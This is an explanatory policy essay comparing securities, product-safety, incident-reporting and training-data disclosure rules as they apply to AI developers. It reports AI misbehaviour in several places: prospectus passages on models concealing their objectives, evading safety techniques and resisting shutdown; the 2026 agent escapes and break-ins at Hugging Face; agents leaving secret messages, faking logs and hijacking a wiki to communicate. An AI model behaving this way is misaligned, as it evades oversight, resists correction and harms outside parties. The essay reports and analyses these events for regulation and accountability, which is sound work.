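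Companies tend to copy last year's report and change a little. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) measured how much each company changed its wording across two decades of filings and compared the changes with later share returns. Shares in companies that changed their wording did worse in the following months than shares in those that didn't. Shorting the first group and buying the second would have earned up to 1.88% a month after standard adjustments for risk. Changes to the risk factors were among the most informative about later returns. But share prices barely moved on the day of filing. Most investors missed the news in the reports until it appeared elsewhere.

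Length may be part of the reason. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, with more repetition and more boilerplate (stock wording that would fit any company). The risk factor requirement was one of the main causes. Some of the text is informative, though. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing more risk write more about it, and that share prices respond. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific risk factors were by counting the names, places, dates and amounts in them, and found that markets reacted more strongly to the more specific ones.

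For AI disclosures, these studies suggest comparing each version with the last, and looking for named models and numbers.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. It had announced a confidential draft on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), so the SEC's staff had months to comment in private first. In mid-November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the offering at 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. The company is selling about 801 million of the shares, and existing shareholders are selling the other 24 million and will keep the proceeds from those shares.

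The risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Long lists are normal in a first sale of shares, the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers add risks freely because a warning costs almost nothing to include and can save the company a great deal of money.

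*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the company says courts have not settled how copyright law and open-source licences apply to training, states a good-faith belief that its use is fair, and acknowledges that it could be liable if it is wrong. This is a sensible approach after *Omnicare*, because it gives the opinion together with the main reason to doubt it. Investors learn about the legal risk, but the novelist from the previous section learns nothing about whether her books were in the data. Press and specialist coverage of the prospectus quotes no list of datasets, no share of synthetic data and no account of what tasks the models practised, and nothing in Regulation S-K specifically requires any of these.

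Anthropic is more open about how its models behave. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage explaining that Claude models write a growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If they misbehave in that work, they could introduce flaws "into the training of future models". This is a provenance risk, similar to but more serious than the accident in which Claude 4 learned Claude 3's inventions from the web. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how well their aims match the developer's) "may decline as a result".

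Anthropic's SEC filing shows the influence of the Facebook case, whether or not the lawyers had it in mind, in that it doesn't present certain risks as merely hypothetical. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) describes a more loosely worded passage, on models that have shown, or could show, self-protective behaviour such as trying to keep running after a shutdown command. That passage names no model, incident or test, so an investor can't tell from it how often this happens or whether it has happened outside a test.

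Anthropic treats unplanned capabilities mostly as a problem of speed. It warns that, with AI contributing to its research, progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted by Ortutay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that a week after the first filing, Anthropic amended its risk factors to add that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Cohen and colleagues would tell investors to look for this kind of change. A journalist reported this one within a day or so, but few companies get that much attention.

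Anthropic's system cards, by contrast, name the models and tests, report hundreds of scores, and describe individual cases of bad behaviour in far more detail than the S-1 does. But they don't say what any of it could cost, and no law gives their readers a right to sue like the one Section 11 gives investors. The system card is the better place to start for learning what the models do, and the S-1 is better for learning what Anthropic will defend in court. Neither document discloses much about training data.

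That division may not last once a developer's shares trade. In a 1998 case about the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that advertisements in medical journals could support a claim under Rule 10b-5, because stock analysts might read them to judge a new drug. Analysts also read system cards, so if courts treated the cards the same way, a knowingly false statement in one could become securities fraud. This would make developers more careful about what they write, but after *Macquarie* they could also reduce their legal risk by writing less.

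Investors have less information about OpenAI. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named the law firms working on its expected offering and drafted mock risk factors for them, starting with the collapse of civilization. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, not through the SEC, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains. A private company can raise billions from large investors without publishing a prospectus, so how much the public can learn about an AI developer depends partly on how it raises money.

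### Informing investors and informing everyone else

Reactions to the prospectus differed. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this level of required transparency was one of the great things about American capital markets. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found much of the prospectus to be repetitive boilerplate, with existential risk mentioned briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. The wording ABC News quotes is indeed passive: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Nolan recalls that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Item 105 doesn't require companies to put probabilities on their risks.

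Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes the more basic objection that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. It even lists the company's public statements about AI risk as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled with Oxfam. He found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

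This is a little unfair as an audit of one company. His examples include a Dutch fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, and Anthropic could hardly list those as risks of its own products. But he is right about the structure, and the sum in the test case shows why. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) identifies several ways that harm to others can also harm the company: an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission in October, uncapped liability for certain third-party claims under some agreements with outside evaluators, and the possibility that a bad enough incident would exceed what the whole insurance industry could pay. The last is a warning to investors about uninsured losses, but it also means that nobody may be able to compensate the people harmed.

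Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", describing the harm the company's products could do to the public. He thinks Anthropic has a particular reason to write one because it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects alongside those of stockholders, and it must report at least every two years on how it has served those people. He writes that its reports so far describe effort rather than results. The statute is a weak basis for demanding more, because it requires the company to send the report only to stockholders, and only those with a large enough holding can sue over whether the directors struck the balance properly. A person who owns no shares can't use the statute, even if the model broke into their systems.

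## What product safety law makes manufacturers warn about and report

A person hurt by a product may have rights against its manufacturer even if they own no shares in the company. Product safety law separately requires manufacturers to label what a product contains, warn of its dangers, and report defects discovered after the sale. These duties begin at different times and require manufacturers to inform different people, and much of the information never reaches the public.

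### Labels

Nearly all packaged food offered for sale in the United States must carry a nutrition label, even if nobody suspects the food is dangerous. Anyone who picks up the packet can read the label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't approve the figures beforehand.

The FDA rarely checks food labels afterwards either. According to Shen and colleagues, the FDA found in random samples in 1994 that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later stopped doing random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vitamins A and C break down in storage, so the 48% figure is probably a poor guide to how often the same labels misstate calories and salt, and the agencies stopped collecting the data that would show this.

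Consumers can't sue under federal food labelling law, but competitors can sue over false advertising. In 2014, the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as "Pomegranate Blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. A jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

Labels can still change what companies put in their food. The FDA required manufacturers to list trans fat from January 2006, and many removed it rather than list it. Shangguan and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*, pooled 60 studies and found that labelling cut the trans fat in products by about 64%. Local bans and lawsuits also pushed manufacturers to remove trans fat, so labelling doesn't account for the whole reduction.

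Since January 2023, American food companies have had to declare sesame as an allergen. Separate rules require them to prevent undeclared allergens from getting into food, and sesame is hard to keep out of a bakery's other products. Several bakeries and restaurant chains found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained any, and declare it, than to keep sesame out. As a result, people with sesame allergies lost foods they had eaten safely for years. The FDA said it didn't support the practice but that it was legal. In 2024, it warned the baker Bimbo for listing sesame and tree nuts on products whose recipes contained neither.

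AI developers could easily do what Bimbo did. If a law requires them to say whether their data contain copyrighted or personal material, writing "may include" is much easier than finding out.

### Warnings

The duty to warn depends on danger, and on what the manufacturer knew or should have known about it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a suit by an asbestos insulation worker, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant they had to keep up with the research and test their own products. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), California's Supreme Court said the duty covers risks "known or knowable" from the best science available when the company sold the product. This standard is stricter than the securities rule on known uncertainties, under which a company that doesn't test can honestly give a low estimate.

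Manufacturers usually have to warn users, but prescription drug makers can generally warn the doctor instead, because the doctor chooses the drug and is better able to understand the warning. The FDA can require a boxed warning, the most serious kind, for risks of death or serious injury. It goes at the top of the prescribing information, where patients and journalists can also read it.

FDA rules require a drug company to add a warning once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a serious hazard. The company must do so even when the link is unproven and it doesn't know how the drug causes harm. By the same logic, the developer in the test case could have warned people that its model can break into computers, even if it didn't know which training step produced that ability.

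Warnings often fail even with expert readers. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in some patients, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Smalley and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, checked prescriptions at three sites for the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell only from 26% to 24% at the first site, from 60% to 58% at the second, and from 30% to 28% at the third. The manufacturer took cisapride off the general market in 2000.

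A drug warning protects the person who takes the drug, but a notice to users that a coding model is good at breaking into computer systems would reach the attackers and miss most of their victims. The people who could act on it are those who defend computer systems, and they would need it before everyone else.

### Defect reports

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers most household goods. Manufacturers, importers and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report even if nobody has been hurt, and they can do so without admitting to a defect.

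The 24-hour reporting deadline is less strict than it sounds. The CPSC's rules allow up to five working days for information to reach the chief executive from an employee who should have understood it, and normally up to ten more for an investigation. But they also treat a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking reasonable care.

The public usually doesn't learn of a defect until the recall, because the Act bars the CPSC from publishing a 15(b) report unless, for example, the company agrees or the Commission finds that public health and safety require it. A company can also withhold the information from the CPSC. The Chinese manufacturer Gree learned in 2012 that its dehumidifiers could catch fire, kept selling them for months, and recalled them only in September 2013. Gree companies agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million in the first corporate criminal case under the Act,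 and in 2023 a jury convicted two American executives of failing to report the defect.

Cars have their own system, which Congress rebuilt after the Firestone disaster. By 2001 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had linked 271 deaths to Firestone tyres that came apart, mostly on Ford Explorers. A researcher at the insurer State Farm had already told NHTSA about 21 such failures in 1998, and Ford had begun replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999. Ford did not tell American regulators about the replacements, because no rule required it to.

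The TREAD Act of 2000 closed that gap. Manufacturers must now tell NHTSA about safety campaigns abroad within five working days. Every quarter, they must also report death and injury claims, complaints and warranty data, whether or not they think anything is wrong. Unlike section 15(b), this quarterly requirement leaves the regulator to judge whether there is a pattern. NHTSA publishes the counts of death and injury claims but keeps the warranty data confidential.

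A 2021 NHTSA order goes further for automated driving by requiring companies to report certain crashes, regardless of fault, if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. The agency publishes the reports, though companies can ask it to black out the description of what happened.

A company can file the reports this rule requires and still withhold important facts, as the robotaxi company Cruise did. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's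 permits the same month. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

Reporting did work in the case of RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach infection. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies had suffered a rare bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 others. The difference could easily have been chance, but the package insert listed the blockage as a possible reaction. By July 1999, a national database had received 15 reports of it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to stop giving the vaccine, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. Doctors knew to look for the blockage partly because the insert had listed it before anyone could prove the link.

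### Incident rules for AI

AI incident reporting is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made it compulsory for general-purpose AI. California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

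| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights (the files that make up the model) or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in the 24-hour case |
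| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | A serious incident with at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it | 15 days at most; 2 or 10 for the worst cases | The national market surveillance authority |

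Nearly all of these triggers apply only after harm has occurred. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's broader definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. DLA Piper adds that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. Only SB 53's item on deception, which New York copied, covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, as section 15(b) does.

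The EU rules borrow some sensible features from older regimes. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a company can file an incomplete report under Article 73 and finish it later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the code of practice, companies should also provide a root cause analysis of the outputs that led to the incident, which is the closest any of these rules comes to covering capability provenance.

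Very little of this information is meant for the public. California's emergency office will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Under SB 53, the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and send the summary to the Legislature and the Governor. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential. SB 53 separately requires developers to publish transparency reports when they release a model. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports.

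### The new EU liability law

Victims who sue can sometimes get information that regulators don't make public. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. American law is less settled, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed.

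Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that a defect is likely. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

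Training records could become evidence in court. If a defective coding model deleted someone's family photographs, that person might get a court order for the developer's records on the 40% of fine-tuning examples that an earlier model wrote. Neither the securities laws nor the incident rules require the developer to publish those records. But the court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The public would mostly see only what appeared in a judgment.

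The directive also allows only people to claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they don't use for work. A developer can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is much harder than showing that the developer itself didn't look. Member states may remove this defence.

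### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it without help, KQED reported, several days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the source. The news then travelled as follows:

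- *July 16.* Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public and mentioned a report to law enforcement. The company didn't know whose agents they were.
- *July 17.* OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- *July 19.* A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd behaviour in a test. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
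- *July 20.* OpenAI found evidence that its agents might have been involved, and contacted Hugging Face again.
- *July 21.* OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

If the reporting period began on July 20, OpenAI went public within a day, ahead of every deadline in the table. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the test run on. If that counts as discovery, even California's 15 days would have run out by mid-June, about a month before the attack. Sabin (2026) also describes, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. However, an escape alone isn't an attack on another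 company, and it probably wouldn't have met any of the legal triggers.

An official from California's emergency office told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack itself "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That seems right for the items on death and injury, since nobody was hurt. The deception item is more arguable, because outside investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the official evidently didn't think the hack showed one.

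Accounts differ on who told the EU about the hack and when. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and Parliament didn't.

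Anthropic itself disclosed its incidents on July 30 and in the weeks after, though it was reviewing old tests after a rival's test had gone badly wrong. Its assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), reports that Claude models broke into outside systems in four cases. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

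Later incidents at OpenAI took longer to become public. Outside researchers discovered that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that its leaders had known for weeks. The company filed a report with the Commission, which wouldn't say when it arrived. The law sets no deadline more specific than "without undue delay". The article also points out that no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

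Nobody has settled whether the EU rules covered these tests. The duties in Article 55 begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and never released. The Act also exempts research. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that the next one may not be. The AI Office first accepted documents that both companies sent voluntarily, then judged them insufficient and issued formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open within weeks and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual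 sales.

Product liability law would have been little help to Hugging Face. Companies can't claim under the new directive, and it doesn't normally cover a product that never left the laboratory.

Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report. The attack has changed what regulation some of them ask for. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the Governor vetoed in 2024, but that in August the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

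### What California says was foreseeable

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on SB 53's incident rule.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they behaved unpredictably and sometimes deceptively to finish a task. According to the complaint, OpenAI then removed the safeguards that its released models have and tested the models in an environment it should have known was weak. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out, while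 telling the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

This resembles *Borel* in that the state judges OpenAI by what an expert in its position should have expected. California argues only that OpenAI knew its models could hack, which doesn't require knowing where that ability came from. The claim about monitoring is weaker. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI's own report describes an internal alert on July 19 that led it to contact Hugging Face. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

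The difference between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told the public may matter more for disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge because, according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details. The independent report on the Hugging Face attack doesn't provide the missing information. Mission Local notes that METR and Redwood Research, the research groups that wrote it, had access to 18 days of activity starting on June 26 and had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded.

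The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Prosecutors usually ask courts to count each misled customer as a violation, which could make the total enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

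### When the clock would start in the test case

Suppose an outside researcher emails the developer on a Monday, some weeks after release, showing that its coding model broke into a real company's network. The company had given permission for the break-in, and nobody lost anything.

Under a rule like section 15(b), the reporting period would start with that email, provided it reached someone who could understand it. The developer would have up to 16 working days: five for the news to reach its leadership, ten to investigate and one to report. It would therefore have to report by the Tuesday three weeks later. The EU and both American states would probably require nothing, because no one has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

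If criminals get there too and permanently shut down a hospital network, the EU code gives the developer two days to report it. The developer has 15 days if the criminals seriously damage property. In California, break-ins that cost victims $4 billion in total would not be reportable unless a single incident caused more than $1 billion of the damage, or people died or were seriously hurt on a comparable scale. A loss of control that injured even one person would be reportable, but that rule doesn't apply here because the model is doing what the criminals ask.

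The duty to warn could have begun much earlier. After Mythos Preview, an expert would expect a model that is very good at writing software to be fairly good at attacking it. A court that followed *Borel* could find that the danger was knowable on the day of release, even though the developer hadn't tested the model's ability to attack software. That would strengthen victims' claims afterwards, but no one would receive a report in the meantime.

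Even a report filed promptly might not mention the earlier model that produced 40% of the fine-tuning examples. Under SB 53, the report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The root cause analysis under the EU code might identify the earlier model if the developer looked that far back, but the AI Office would receive that finding in confidence.

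## What developers say about their training data

California's AB 2013 and Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act require developers to publish some information about their models' training data. By December 2026, most of the large developers had published statements under one or both laws. A novelist usually can't tell from these statements whether a model was trained on her books.

### The two laws side by side

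California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added Civil Code section 3111. It requires the developer of a generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets before Californians can use the system. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the bill's author wanted people to be able to compare competing systems and make up for their shortcomings. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones. It does not exempt small companies, and a company that fine-tunes another company's model may also have to post a summary. The law exempts only systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

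Article 53(1)(d) has applied to new general-purpose models on the EU market since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Developers, including those of open-source models, must publish the summary by launch day, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). If they later train the model on new data that changes their answers on the form, they must update the summary within six months.

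The table sets California's twelve topics against the nearest part of the EU form.

| California's topic | Nearest EU requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; names of crawlers; a list of top web domains |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | One of three size ranges for each type of data |
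| 4. Types of data points or labels | Types of content, and languages |
| 5. Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | How the developer respects copyright owners' opt-outs |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for what type of data |
| 7. Whether the data include personal information | Whether the developer trained on its users' data |
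| 8. Whether the data include aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data | How it removes illegal content |
| 10. When the data were collected | The latest collection date, and the period of any web crawling |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Names of the marketed models that generated the data, and information about any others |

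The EU form has three sections. In the first, the developer identifies itself and its model, names any marketed model that it modified, and ticks the size ranges. For text these are under 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The second section, on sources, has six parts:

- *Public datasets.* The developer must name and link each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type that it used. It can describe the rest in general terms.
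- *Private datasets.* For data licensed from rightsholders, a yes and the type of data are enough. The developer has to name datasets from other third parties only if they are already publicly known.
- *Scraped data.* This part covers the crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection period, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
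- *User data.* The developer states whether it trained on conversations with the model, or on data from its other services.
- *Synthetic data.* This includes distillation and feedback from other models.
- *Other sources*, such as print material that the developer digitised, or examples that it paid people to write.

The third section covers opt-outs and illegal content. It expressly leaves out how the developer selects data to make the model more capable.

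The domain rule is the most concrete requirement in either law. A large developer that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, and a small one 1,000. The novelist's own website would probably be too small for either list, but a big pirate library should appear on the large developer's. The Commission tells rightsholders in its *General FAQ* to expect this list. It recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer questions about domains too small to be on it.

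In the test case, the EU form would require the developer to name the earlier model that wrote the fine-tuning examples if that model was on the market, and to give some information about it if it wasn't. The developer wouldn't have to disclose the 40% figure, because the Commission decided not to require the exact mix of data. Under AB 2013, the developer could answer with just "yes, we used synthetic data". Neither the EU form nor AB 2013 has an entry for the tasks a model practised in reinforcement learning.

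The EU's AI Office enforces the European duty and has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says the AI Office will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

California's law is much weaker on enforcement. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that AB 2013 has no penalty or enforcement mechanism of its own. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a legislative committee expected the state to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and California's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. That law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, is also the basis for part of the state's suit against OpenAI. Private citizens can use it only if they lost money or property because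 of the violation, and a novelist could hardly show that a vague disclosure caused such a loss. The state would also have to persuade a court that a summary was too vague, and the statute never defines how detailed a "high-level summary" must be (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026).

### The California filings

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 260 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, data from its users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The data total "trillions of tokens" and include "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain". The company started collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The only topic in either law that connects data to abilities is how the data further the system's purpose.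 On this topic, OpenAI writes that the data help its systems "better understand human language and the world".

Anthropic's filing is longer and follows the order of the statute. Anthropic adds that it runs its own general-purpose web crawler, and that personal information is only "incidentally" present in what the crawler collects. But Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* identifies several gaps. Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", though Meta had already used about 15 trillion for a model it released in 2024. It refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't contain the dates. It gives no dates of first use. It says its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in what it collected, which would be true of any dataset.

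The title of Johnston's article comes from an AI detector that classed Anthropic's whole filing as machine-written. The PDF's title still began with "[DRAFT]". Neither would matter if the contents were accurate and complete. The missing dates are the stronger complaint, because the statute explicitly requires them, however "high-level" is read. Johnston nevertheless thinks the filing may be the best of its kind.

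xAI filed as well, although it is challenging the law in court. According to Popular AI, its statement also consists of broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. The three companies differ in small ways. OpenAI gives dates that Anthropic omits, for instance, and Anthropic mentions a crawler that OpenAI leaves out. But Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies a specific dataset, so a reader who took the best answer from each would still not know the name of one.

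PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) predicted in January that these filings would set the standard for other developers. They may have done so. Thinking Machines, a newer developer, stated in the training data document for its first open model, Inkling, that the data included public domain content and content that "may be subject to intellectual property protection". Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the document, as he wrote in *Inkling*.

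### From five European summaries to eighty

The main record of the training data summaries that developers have published in Europe comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. In January 2026, two of its researchers and a colleague from Mozilla searched for these summaries and found five, including a Microsoft document that wasn't presented as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty to publish had applied for more than five months, but developers could not yet be fined for ignoring it.

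That changed around August 2, evidently because companies that had not acted on the legal duty alone now faced the threat of fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, though the model came out the previous December, and the company's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated July 29. On August 7, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) put the count at 39. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and named 46 models whose summaries appeared to be missing.

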